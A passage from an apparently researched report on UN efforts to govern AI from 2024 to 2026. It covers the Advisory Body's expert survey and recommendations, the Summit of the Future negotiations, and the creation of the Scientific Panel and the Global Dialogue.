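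The Body's other main evidence was a survey of 348 experts from 68 countries, which Gill's office ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. Respondents rated from one to five how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm from AI would become substantially worse or more widespread over the next 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned about harm from AI. The figure was 78 per cent for damage to the reliability of information, 75 per cent for the use of AI by states in armed conflict, 74 per cent for inequality in who controls the technology, and 72 per cent for malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups.

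Fewer than half were that concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended, or about harmful interactions between systems. The 18-month horizon may explain part of this, since someone who feared losing control of AI in 2030 could still give a low score. Respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about unintended autonomous action than those within it, averaging 3.28 against 2.95.

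The survey is useful mainly for showing which problems worried the people the UN was consulting. It does not show what AI experts in general believe. The office invited people from its own and the Body's networks, including participants in the deep dives, and then asked for referrals to reach neglected regions. Half the respondents came from the Western group, and 72 were American, compared with 14 from China. Many specialised in law, ethics or policy rather than in building AI.

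### The seven recommendations

The Body released its final report on 19 September 2024 and described it as a majority consensus, which members supported broadly without endorsing every point. Its first recommendation was an international scientific panel, whose members would serve voluntarily and in a personal capacity. They would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on its uses for development, and extra reports when a new danger emerged, since reporting only every few years, as the climate panel does, would have been too slow.

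Governments would discuss the findings twice a year in a policy dialogue held alongside existing UN meetings, but they would not negotiate rules there. One session might focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Companies and civil society would take part, and states could voluntarily report AI incidents that their own agencies had struggled to handle.

The Body also wanted an AI standards exchange. By its count, the main international standards organisations had published three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, but they had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and point out gaps, but unlike ICAO it would not carry out audits.

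Two of the recommendations were for countries that could not afford to develop AI themselves. A capacity development network would connect training centres, ideally one or two in each region, and give officials, researchers and entrepreneurs access to teachers, data and computing power. A global fund would help to pay for this with money, equipment and services from governments and companies. The Body had in mind a "relatively modest" fund that could, for example, help developers train a small model to advise farmers in their own language. It did not promise poor countries the computing power that even rich ones struggled to buy, and it set no target for the size of the fund.

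The sixth recommendation was a global AI data framework, which would set common definitions and principles for AI training data. It would include standards for recording where data came from and template contracts for sharing it across borders. It would also use data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on terms its owners set. The framework would not create new legal rights over data, and the Body did not think it needed to be binding.

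The last proposal was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, which would support the other bodies, advise the Secretary-General and coordinate the agencies already working on AI. The Body counted 29 documents on AI from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding, and found no overall strategy behind them. The office was to concentrate on civilian uses, although military use was among the experts' greatest worries in the survey.

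### Why the Body did not propose an agency

The Body gave two main reasons for not recommending an agency in 2024. Its consultations had persuaded it that nobody had made the case for one with powers of verification and enforcement, and governments were reluctant to create an expensive new organisation. It preferred proposals that states could carry out within about a year.

The Advisory Body also doubted the analogies. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and governments control much of the material and equipment. But companies develop much of the most capable AI, and the Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. It still thought an agency might become necessary. Such an agency could set safety standards, monitor systems that threatened international peace, investigate incidents and check that states met their obligations.

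The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI suggested three developments that might reopen the question of an AI agency. The first is that developers are about to build systems that nobody could control or contain. The second is that somebody releases systems that investigators cannot trace to any person, company or state. The third is that AI shows signs of superintelligence, which the Body did not see in the systems of 2024. The scientific panel could commission research on these thresholds, but only member states could decide to start negotiations.

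These conditions are hard to apply because the Body did not say how anyone would recognise superintelligence, or what would happen if the scientists thought a system uncontrollable and its developer disagreed. Timing is a more serious problem. The Body admitted that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear, and it had estimated in its interim report that verification and enforcement would take more than three years to set up. If governments began negotiating only when a company was close to building an uncontrollable system, inspections would probably start long after the system was built.

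On the other hand, an agency founded in 2024 would have had no treaty to enforce and no agreed test to apply. Governments could have pointed to it as proof that they were dealing with the problem. A panel and a dialogue would be useful even if no agency followed, and could help governments reach the agreement that an agency needs. The IPCC, for example, began work in 1988, four years before governments adopted the UN climate convention.

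That defence is a better justification for the order of the steps than for the lack of preparation for the later ones. The Body could have asked willing states to test inspection methods in a few data centres, or to draft treaty provisions in advance, without asking anyone to pay for a new organisation. Governments were more cautious than the Body. Three days after it reported, they agreed in the Global Digital Compact to pursue the panel and the dialogue, but postponed or set aside most of its other proposals.

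## What governments accepted and removed at the Summit of the Future, 2024

The Summit of the Future took place at UN headquarters in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. On the first day governments adopted three texts, published together as the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). The longest, the Pact for the Future, lists 56 actions on subjects ranging from hunger to outer space. Its two annexes are the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital policy and AI, and the Declaration on Future Generations, which covers people not yet born. None of the three is a treaty. Governments promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but did not endorse an envoy for future generations or give the Secretary-General standing powers in a crisis.

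### How states negotiated the texts

Two ambassadors, one from a developed and one from a developing country, led the talks on each text. Germany and Namibia led on the Pact, Sweden and Zambia on the Compact, and Jamaica and the Netherlands on the Declaration. These co-facilitators wrote a first version, called the zero draft, collected comments from delegations and issued revisions. They could not impose a clause, but they decided how to reconcile conflicting requests, and a delegation that disliked their wording had to persuade them to change it. Namibia's president, Nangolo Mbumba, said the negotiations lasted 18 months, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024).

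Companies, researchers and campaigners could comment on the drafts but not negotiate them. In May 2024, civil society groups met in Nairobi and formed coalitions on AI governance, future generations and other subjects to contribute ideas to the summit, as one of the organisers recalled in Digital Watch's *Saturday Opening Ceremony* (2024).

Near the end of the negotiations, the co-facilitators put drafts under a "silence procedure", which treats a text as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. Delegations broke the silence repeatedly in the weeks before the summit, and each objection reopened part of the text. A late objection can give a delegation more leverage than an early one, because the co-facilitators have less time to find another solution before some fifty presidents and prime ministers arrive.

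### Russia's amendment and the African motion

When the meeting opened on Sunday 22 September, nobody knew whether the Pact would pass. Guterres had brought three speeches, one for approval, one for rejection and one for an unclear result, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, spoke first. "No one is happy with this pact," he said, and proposed an amendment.

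Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact saying that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's jurisdiction, that decisions made between governments should come first, and that the UN should avoid duplicating work. Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) says the amendment would in effect have played down the role of civil society and the private sector. Vershinin also complained that states dissatisfied with the text had not had a chance to negotiate further, and accused Western countries of trying to impose new obligations.

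The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, responded by moving that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The Assembly votes on such a motion first, and if it passes, the amendment never comes to a vote. Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion, and it passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The other 28 members did not vote. ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'* lists Russia's supporters as Iran, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria. Venezuela co-sponsored the amendment but is not on the list.

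The Charter already forbids the UN to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and many developing countries value that rule highly. A direct vote would have forced them to side with Russia or oppose a principle they believe in. The African states' motion let them object to reopening the deal without taking a position on non-interference. It also made it harder for Russia to present the dispute as one between itself and the West.

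The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote as resolution 79/1 (UN General Assembly, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024). Russia did not ask for a recorded vote on the whole text. Vershinin had said that Russia would distance itself from the consensus if the amendment failed, DW reported, and it did so, which let the resolution stand but signaled that Russia didn't consider itself committed to the contents. Argentina did much the same, and its president, Javier Milei, told the Assembly two days later that his country dissented from the Pact.

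Before the opening speeches, the Secretariat also told delegations that the Secretary-General would submit proposals on the resources needed from 2025 onward. States had therefore agreed to the tasks before agreeing on how to fund them.

### What happened to each proposal

The table compares the main proposals of Guterres and his AI Advisory Body with the texts that states adopted.

| Proposal | What states adopted | Operative verb |
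| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel on AI | A panel within the UN, with its size, tasks and membership left to a later resolution | Commit to establish |
| Global dialogue on AI | A dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, with its terms also left for later | Commit to initiate |
| Global AI fund | A paper on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building; no fund and no amount | Request |
| AI standards exchange | An appeal to standards organisations to collaborate; no exchange | Call on |
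| UN office for AI | A proposal from the Secretary-General for a wider digital office, for the Assembly to consider | Request |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | A neutral acknowledgement of the Secretary-General's proposal | Take note of |
| Commission or other forum on future generations | A single high-level meeting in the Assembly session of 2028 to 2029 | Decide to convene |
| Emergency Platform | A review of ways to improve the UN's response to global shocks, within existing powers | Request |
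| New role for the Trusteeship Council | Nothing; none of the 56 actions deals with the Council | None |
| Global risk report every five years | No such report; only a general instruction to improve foresight at the UN | Request |

Most of the Pact's 56 actions use the phrase "We decide to", but many of those decisions concern matters outside the Assembly's control. In Action 1, states decide to "remove all obstacles to sustainable development", which had no automatic effect. The promise to establish the AI panel uses a softer verb, "commit", but it comes with a procedure, which mattered more than the verb. States asked the President of the Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators before September 2025 to work out the terms of the panel and the dialogue. The Assembly adopted those terms the following year.

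States asked the Secretary-General only for financing options that took the Advisory Body's idea of an AI fund into account. Some press coverage made the outcome sound firmer. Euronews (2024), for example, reported that the Compact called on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund.

### The Compact's AI paragraphs from draft to draft

Sweden and Zambia issued the zero draft of the Compact in April 2024, five months before the Advisory Body's final report, though they could draw on its interim report and on Guterres's 2023 brief. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) reproduces both the zero draft and the first revision, from May 2024. In the zero draft, the scientific panel would report every six months, issue early warnings when necessary, and help develop common definitions and methods for assessing AI. The first revision extended the panel's scope to other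 emerging technologies but dropped the six-month interval and the early warnings.

In the adopted version, the panel covers AI alone. It is to promote "scientific understanding", rather than the scientific consensus sought in both earlier drafts, through assessments of AI's impact, risks and opportunities. The text sets no timetable for reports and does not mention warnings or methods. But states added "independent" to the panel's title and required balanced geographic representation. The geographic requirement mattered most to developing countries, which had little reason to trust a panel drawn mainly from American, European and Chinese institutions.

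The dialogue changed more than the panel did. In the zero draft, it was an annual meeting of experts from civil society, universities, companies and government AI safety institutes, who would promote safety standards developed through the national AI safety summits. The May revision replaced it with an "International Contact Group on AI Governance" of government officials responsible for AI safety. Others could contribute only from outside, for example through the annual AI for Good Summit. Such a group might have done useful technical work, but in the spring of 2024 only a handful of mostly rich countries had an AI safety institute. States eventually agreed on a Global Dialogue open to governments and all relevant stakeholders, and dropped "annual" and the references to safety institutes and safety summits. This version is more inclusive but much vaguer about what participants should discuss.

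Both drafts included a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies, which the Secretary-General would establish under his own authority. It would start in 2025 with $100 million in voluntary contributions and pay for training, data sets and computing power. An equal split among the members of the Group of 77 and China would have given each country roughly $750,000, enough for some courses and a little computing time. States still removed both the fund and the figure, and postponed the decision by asking for financing options by September 2025.

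Smaller edits also weakened the text. The co-facilitators first described the UN's role in international AI governance as "central". In May they changed this to "vital", and in the adopted text it is "important". The zero draft would have committed states to adhere to UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The May revision listed the Recommendation among "voluntary instruments", and under the adopted Compact states only take it into account. The zero draft also scheduled a high-level review of the Compact every two years, starting in the 2025 to 2026 session. States agreed to only one review, in the 2027 to 2028 session.

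The plan for a digital office changed in a similar way, and each change gave governments another chance to limit the office or refuse it. In the zero draft, states recommended that the Assembly establish an office for digital and emerging technology in the Secretariat. By May they asked only for a proposal for the office, which would absorb the existing technology envoy's staff and resources. The final version also requires the Secretary-General to consult member states before making the proposal and to include details of how they would renew the office's mandate.

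Although other edits weakened the text, one added a commitment to human oversight of AI, which the zero draft had not included among the aims of international governance. In the adopted version, states promise to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems in line with international law. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* lists this as paragraph 55(d), just before the commitments on the panel and the dialogue.

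### The Special Envoy and paragraph 32(a)

In 2023, Guterres asked states to endorse the appointment of a Special Envoy for Future Generations, and the Oxford group wanted them to welcome it. In paragraph 43 of the third revision of the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), states only "take note of" the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint an envoy to support the Declaration's implementation.

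The sentence did not change again. Its number became 32(a) only because the final version does not number the 11 preamble paragraphs. States were still editing other parts of the Declaration, deleting a phrase about seeking a safer world without nuclear weapons, adding praise for family-friendly policies, and softening a promise to expand legal routes for migrants. The clause on the envoy had presumably become a settled compromise that supporters could not strengthen and opponents no longer needed to oppose.

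Young people were still asking for the envoy on 21 September, the day before the adoption, when Saumya Aggarwal of Youth for Peace International presented recommendations from a youth gathering at the UN that included creating the post. By then the third revision had been public for some time, and reopening one clause would have encouraged governments to reopen others.

"Take note of" is neutral wording and does not express support for the envoy, although a United Nations page that tracks the Declaration's commitments says the clause "supports the creation" of the post. States did not forbid the appointment, so Guterres could still make it with whatever money he could find. But he could not tell the budget committee that governments had asked for the post, which would have helped his case.

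The third revision and the final text both provide for a high-level Assembly meeting on future generations during the session that begins in September 2028, with a report from the Secretary-General. This is all that remains of the commission Guterres proposed. Governments can do little more at a single meeting after four years than report what they have done.

### What the Compact and the Declaration contain

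The Compact has five objectives:

1. Close digital divides and speed up progress on the UN's development goals.
2. Let more people and countries take part in the digital economy and benefit from it.
3. Build an open, safe digital space that respects human rights.
4. Advance responsible and compatible ways of governing data.
5. Improve the international governance of AI.

Some of the commitments under these headings are concrete. States promised to find ways to pay for connecting the 2.6 billion people still offline, and to connect every school and hospital to the internet. They also promised not to shut down the internet. They called on companies to label or watermark AI-generated material, and on social media platforms to give researchers access to data. They asked an existing UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group on data governance, with a report due by the 2026–2027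 session. This group was the closest they came to the global AI data framework the Advisory Body had proposed three days earlier.

States limited the Compact to the non-military domain. They addressed military AI only in the Pact, where they agreed to keep assessing its risks and to continue talks on autonomous weapons "with urgency".

The Declaration contains ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine paragraphs on how governments and the UN should carry them out, for example through better forecasting and assessments of a policy's future effects. The principles include peace, human rights, sustainable development, a healthy environment, gender equality and the responsible use of technology. States defined future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist". Guterres had wanted this definition because politicians often treat youth programmes as if they were policies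 for people not yet born. In the Pact, states recognised children and young people as a distinct group.

Hale and colleagues were largely right to fear that delegations would overload the Declaration. Its commitments cover migration, ageing populations, physical education and the return of looted art. These may be worthwhile goals, but their relevance to people living centuries from now is unclear. Most would help people alive today, and many mention "future generations" only at the end of the sentence or not at all.

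In the second paragraph of the Pact, which was adopted without a vote, heads of state and government acknowledge that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". But the Pact doesn't define or list these risks, and nuclear war is the only one it discusses at any length in such terms. Action 26 adds some work on biological threats. The words "catastrophic" and "existential" don't appear in the Declaration, where the subject would seem to belong. The Declaration commits states to prepare for "future global shocks" and to develop stronger analysis of risks, but it doesn't include Guterres's suggested commitment to humanity's continued existence.

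The Declaration does not mention AI either. Its closest passage is a pledge to reduce the risks of "existing, new and emerging technologies". In the Compact, states acknowledged that emerging technologies create new risks for humanity, "some of which are not yet fully known", and left the panel to study the risks of AI. They did not take up Guterres's 2023 request for joint research on making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, or his suggestion that a minimum share of AI investment go to this research. States promised human oversight in these texts, which is relevant to the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but they did not say how they would ensure it.

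### The main disputes

#### Sovereignty

Russia's amendment was the most visible part of a wider argument about sovereignty. Some governments fear that a UN mandate to deal with a crisis could be used to interfere in the country where the crisis started. Guterres replied that pandemics and financial crashes cross borders, so a response that had to wait for each government's permission would come too late. Both concerns are reasonable, but states accepted mainly the first. In Action 54 they adopted his description of a complex global shock almost unchanged, but added that an armed conflict is not by itself such a shock and that national ownership and consent must guide any response. The action allows the Secretary-General to convene states and promote coordination, which he could already do, and does not include the name "Emergency Platform".

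Russia had also secured much of what it wanted before it proposed the amendment. In Action 38, states reaffirm the "intergovernmental character" of the UN and the central role of states, and in the Pact's opening pages they promise to respect each other's sovereignty. The amendment therefore looks partly like an attempt to demonstrate strength, but with only seven votes it showed how little support Russia had.

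#### Human rights

Supporters of strong human rights language argued that governments now use digital tools to watch and silence people, so a digital agreement without such language would protect those governments rather than the people. Other governments suspect that outsiders invoke human rights selectively, and want economic rights to count for as much as free speech. Both sides gained something in the Compact. States promised to respect human rights throughout the life of a technology, and the list of rights in the Compact's principles now includes the right to development, which was not in the zero draft.

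Governments weakened proposals for new institutions more than statements of principle. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have proposed a UN advisory service on digital human rights to guide governments and companies on request. Under the May draft, states would have supported the service as long as voluntary contributions paid for it. In the adopted text, they only acknowledge the "ongoing efforts" of the human rights office to provide such a service within its existing mandate. The wording on internet shutdowns, however, became simpler and arguably stronger. The drafts had allowed restrictions that met tests such as necessity and proportionality, but in the final version states promise to refrain from shutdowns and from "measures that target Internet access".

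#### Development finance

For most developing countries, money was the central issue. Uganda, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the summit that the gap between rich and poor countries was widening, and Liberia said that developing countries' debt burden was four times larger than a decade earlier. Developing countries wanted cheaper loans and more votes at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Rich countries replied, in effect, that such decisions belong to the boards of those institutions, where they hold most of the votes. The Pact reflects both positions. It contains six actions on reforming international finance, but states only "encourage", "invite" and "urge" the Fund and the Bank to act, and they promised to respect governance arrangements that are independent of the UN.

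The Compact's development targets lost most of their numbers. The zero draft called for basic broadband subscriptions costing less than 2 per cent of the average income of the poorest 40 per cent of a country's people, access for everybody to a connection of at least 10 megabits per second, and basic digital skills for 80 per cent of adults. The adopted text replaced these figures with costs "accessible to the widest section of the population", "sufficient speeds" and skills for "as many as possible". Governments that expected to miss the targets or to pay for them had an obvious interest in this change. Alison Gillwald, director of Research ICT Africa, complained in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* of a "significant erosion" of equity and of commitments to solidarity funding in the final version.

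#### Climate

Samoa, speaking for small island states, called climate change an existential threat and asked governments to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. Oil producers had reasons to resist new language on fossil fuels, and many poorer countries argue that those who emitted the most should cut first and pay more. In the Pact, negotiators avoided a new bargain by repeating the temperature goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement and parts of the decision reached at the annual climate conference in Dubai in 2023. After the Declaration's third revision, they also amended its climate commitment to make states' responsibilities depend on their "respective capabilities in the light of different national circumstances", a phrase from the Paris Agreement. The Declaration therefore asked for no more on climate than governments had already promised.

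#### The UN's digital role

Some states wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance because most developing countries had no part in the main initiatives outside it. Others wanted a smaller UN role and pointed to the work already under way at the OECD, the G7 and the AI safety summits. They doubted that diplomats in New York could keep up with the technology, and feared that a forum of 193 governments would push out the companies and engineers who understood it. A new office in New York could also compete with UN agencies in Geneva, such as the ITU, that already worked on AI. States therefore agreed that the Compact's measures should "complement" other efforts and that agencies would act within their existing mandates. The United States and China both accepted this wording, which does not affect either of them much.

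### Whether the result was an achievement

Guterres told the summit that the Compact was the first "truly universal agreement" on the governance and risks of AI. That was generous, since nearly every state had already accepted UNESCO's Recommendation, and the Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote earlier in 2024. But the Compact's promise of permanent institutions was new, and it was a real advance on the Panel on Digital Cooperation, which five years earlier had not tried to choose between its three models.

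The summit also deserves credit for reaching agreement in a difficult political setting. Russia was at war with Ukraine, the Security Council had been unable to stop the fighting in Gaza, and the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Agreement on the 56 actions was uncertain enough that Guterres had prepared spare speeches in case it failed. Iceland's representative called the outcome a cause for celebration. Governments also formally promised a scientific panel only three days after the Advisory Body's final report recommended one.

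Others were less impressed. Diplomats quoted in TAG24's *UN adopts pact promising to build "brighter future" for humanity* called the text "lukewarm" and "disappointing". Dialogue Initiatives' *An Uncertain Summit, Amidst an Uncertain Future for the UN* stressed that the Pact is a non-binding plan. Niria Alicía Garcia, one of three young people who spoke at the opening, regretted that the Pact did not mention the communities on the front line of environmental damage. Critics could add that governments repeated many promises they were already breaking. The Pact largely recommitted governments to the development goals, which Brazil told the same meeting were on course to become the UN's "biggest failure".

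The critics have the better case on future generations. After three years of work, governments had defined future people and planned to discuss them in 2028 or 2029, but had given nobody a mandate to speak for them in the meantime. The supporters are closer to the truth on AI, although the Compact settled little about what the new bodies would do. A panel that reports often and chooses its own questions could be valuable even if it can't compel anyone, but it would probably be too slow to matter if governments had to approve every sentence. States left that choice to the negotiations on the panel's terms of reference.

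## Creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, 2025 to February 2026

General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025, does not require governments to approve the Panel's reports. The Panel's 40 members can therefore publish in their own words, without waiting for 193 delegations to agree. But governments limited them to summarising existing research once a year and barred them from prescribing policy or covering military AI.

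The President of the Assembly chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators of the negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. They first consulted governments on 17 January 2025. A paper of possible elements followed in February and a zero draft on 19 March. According to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, delegations went through the zero draft five times. The co-facilitators then issued four revisions. On 17 July, Costa Rica's ambassador, Chan Valverde (2025), and her Spanish colleague wrote to delegations that the last revision was under a silence procedure, meaning it would be considered agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one presumably did, because the Assembly adopted a somewhat different text more than five weeks later.

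### From the zero draft to the final text

Two questions changed in almost every draft: who would choose the Panel, and what the Dialogue would lead to.

| Text | Who chooses the Panel | What follows from the Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A co-chairs' summary |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General, appoints 40 members | A summary and an Assembly declaration on AI governance |
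| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40 and the Assembly appoints them | A summary and a chapter on AI in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same, without the word "closed" and with at most two members per nationality | A summary and an Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but with the limit applied to affiliation instead of nationality | A summary and a negotiated declaration that companies and others could also endorse |
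| Resolution, 26 August | The same, with both limits | A summary and "common understandings" among governments |

The zero draft proposed 60 members on two levels, with 20 experts and 40 elected advisers. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the experts would have defined the research areas, set up working groups and overseen every report, while the advisers contributed. States would therefore have had elected members who did not control the science. By May the co-facilitators had replaced the two levels with a single panel of 40, and the size did not change again.

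The appointments caused more trouble. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that states would have elected their half of the appointment committee in a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the Assembly. The Plenary would also have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. A June revision removed both the committee and the Plenary. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation that had welcomed the committee, called the new version "a clear regression".

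The organisation had a point, since the change left one official to draw up the whole list. But the Plenary would have given governments regular chances to pressure the scientists, and electing a committee to appoint a panel would have taken time. States kept some influence through nominations. In July the co-facilitators removed the reference to candidates nominated by member states, but the resolution restored it, along with the limit on nationality. Without that limit, American or Chinese researchers from different universities could have filled a large share of the seats.

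#### Policy advice

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed that the Panel scan for new developments, give "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies, and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. The zero draft, reproduced in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments (ICC (2025)), still called for "timely and adaptive outputs" and for analysis of AI's capabilities and biases. In June the co-facilitators limited the Panel to existing research and added that its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

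The climate panel works under a similar rule. The Scientific Panel can report, for instance, that tests before release find a certain share of dangerous faults and that countries with mandatory tests have fewer accidents, but it can't tell governments to make tests mandatory. A clear finding often makes the policy obvious, so the rule is less restrictive than it sounds. It does prevent the scientists from choosing between goals such as safety and cheap access, because governments are accountable for that choice.

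#### Military AI

The Compact already excluded military matters, but negotiators made the exclusion more explicit with each draft. In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), they only recalled that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. In the third, they stated that the resolution itself did "not touch" military uses. The fourth extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, so neither could take up military uses on its own initiative. The Assembly kept that wording.

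The boundary between civilian and military AI will be hard to apply because the same general-purpose model can find weaknesses in a hospital's computers for a criminal or in an air defence system for an army. The Panel may assess the model's ability to find such weaknesses but not its use by armed forces, which governments discuss in separate UN talks. Excluding military use probably made the resolution easier for the main military powers to accept.

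#### Money

The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat drawing on the UN's digital office, the ITU and UNESCO. In June the co-facilitators dropped these names and asked for support "within existing resources and mandate", according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The final resolution keeps that condition. It also encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, partly to pay for travel from developing countries, and requires that the contributions be disclosed publicly. Without disclosure, an AI company could quietly help to pay for a panel that assesses its products.

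### The rules for the Panel

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation, and none may be a UN employee. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates with published criteria and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He must look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. He must also take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states.

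Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed. The second revision would only have encouraged disclosure. The resolution does not say which interests disqualify a candidate or when a member must stay out of a discussion, so a scientist with a large holding of AI shares complies by declaring it.

The panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The panel produces one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", and presents it at the Global Dialogue. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs also update the Assembly and hear governments' views, which they need not follow.

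The phrase about briefs is ambiguous. A strict reading makes them part of the annual report, so the Panel could have to wait up to a year to respond to a new danger. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel treats them as separate publications and calls the Panel an "early-warning system", although states had removed early warnings from the text. Publishing them separately would be more useful, and governments have no obvious legal way to stop the Panel from doing so.

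A more serious limit is that the Panel has no right to demand information from companies or governments. The companies that build the newest AI systems hold much of the best evidence about them. Members can ask for it or rely on what the companies publish.

### The rules for the Dialogue

The Dialogue takes place once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments attached it to existing meetings: the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026, and a UN forum on science, technology and innovation in New York in 2027. Small delegations save a journey this way. Each session has a plenary open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society, a segment for ministers and other senior officials, the Panel's presentation, and discussions on particular themes. States listed seven topics:

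1. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems.
2. Gaps in countries' capacity, including access to applications and powerful computers.
3. The social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI.
4. Compatibility between different approaches to AI governance.
5. Human rights.
6. Transparency, accountability and human oversight.
7. Open-source software, open data and open AI models.

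The President of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They pick the main topics and write a summary of the discussion. The summary is their own account, so governments do not have to agree to it and cannot block it. For 2026 the President chose Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

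The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into the review of the Compact during the Assembly session of 2027 to 2028, where states may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. In July 2025 the co-facilitators had still proposed "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. Common understandings could mean a detailed text or a single page, and the resolution does not specify what happens if governments fail to agree.

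The President of the Assembly launched the Dialogue at an informal meeting in New York on 25 September 2025. Guterres told the meeting that innovation could thrive "guided by shared standards and common purpose", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The first full session followed in Geneva in July 2026.

### Choosing the 40 members

The UN took applications for the Scientific Panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 unpaid seats. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. Guterres announced his 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted to appoint them eight days later. He submitted exactly as many names as there were seats, so the list was closed in practice, although states had deleted the word "closed" from the resolution.

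The Panel's 21 men and 19 women come from all five UN regions. IISD lists members from Latvia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, among other countries, and two from Germany. The United States and China also have two each, the most the rules allow. The Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist who studied how computers can capture the meaning of words. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

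The limit of two members per country is severe for the United States, which has many more leading AI researchers than most countries on the list. The Panel may have lost some technical knowledge as a result, but it gained members who have seen how AI works in places with poor internet connections or in languages that the large companies neglect. Governments in those places have more reason to believe its reports. The exchange seems reasonable for a body that summarises research instead of producing it.

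On 3 March the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that grew out of a decision by about 30 countries. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that scientists still did not know how to build AI that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people. Ressa, a journalist, had earlier become vice-chair of the Internet Governance Forum's Leadership Panel.

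### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly had adopted the resolution in August without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

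Ukraine objected to one nominee, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, an expert on AI regulation and ethics. Its delegate said that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine otherwise supported the Panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, abstaining was the mildest way to object to one of them. The UN's meeting summary includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

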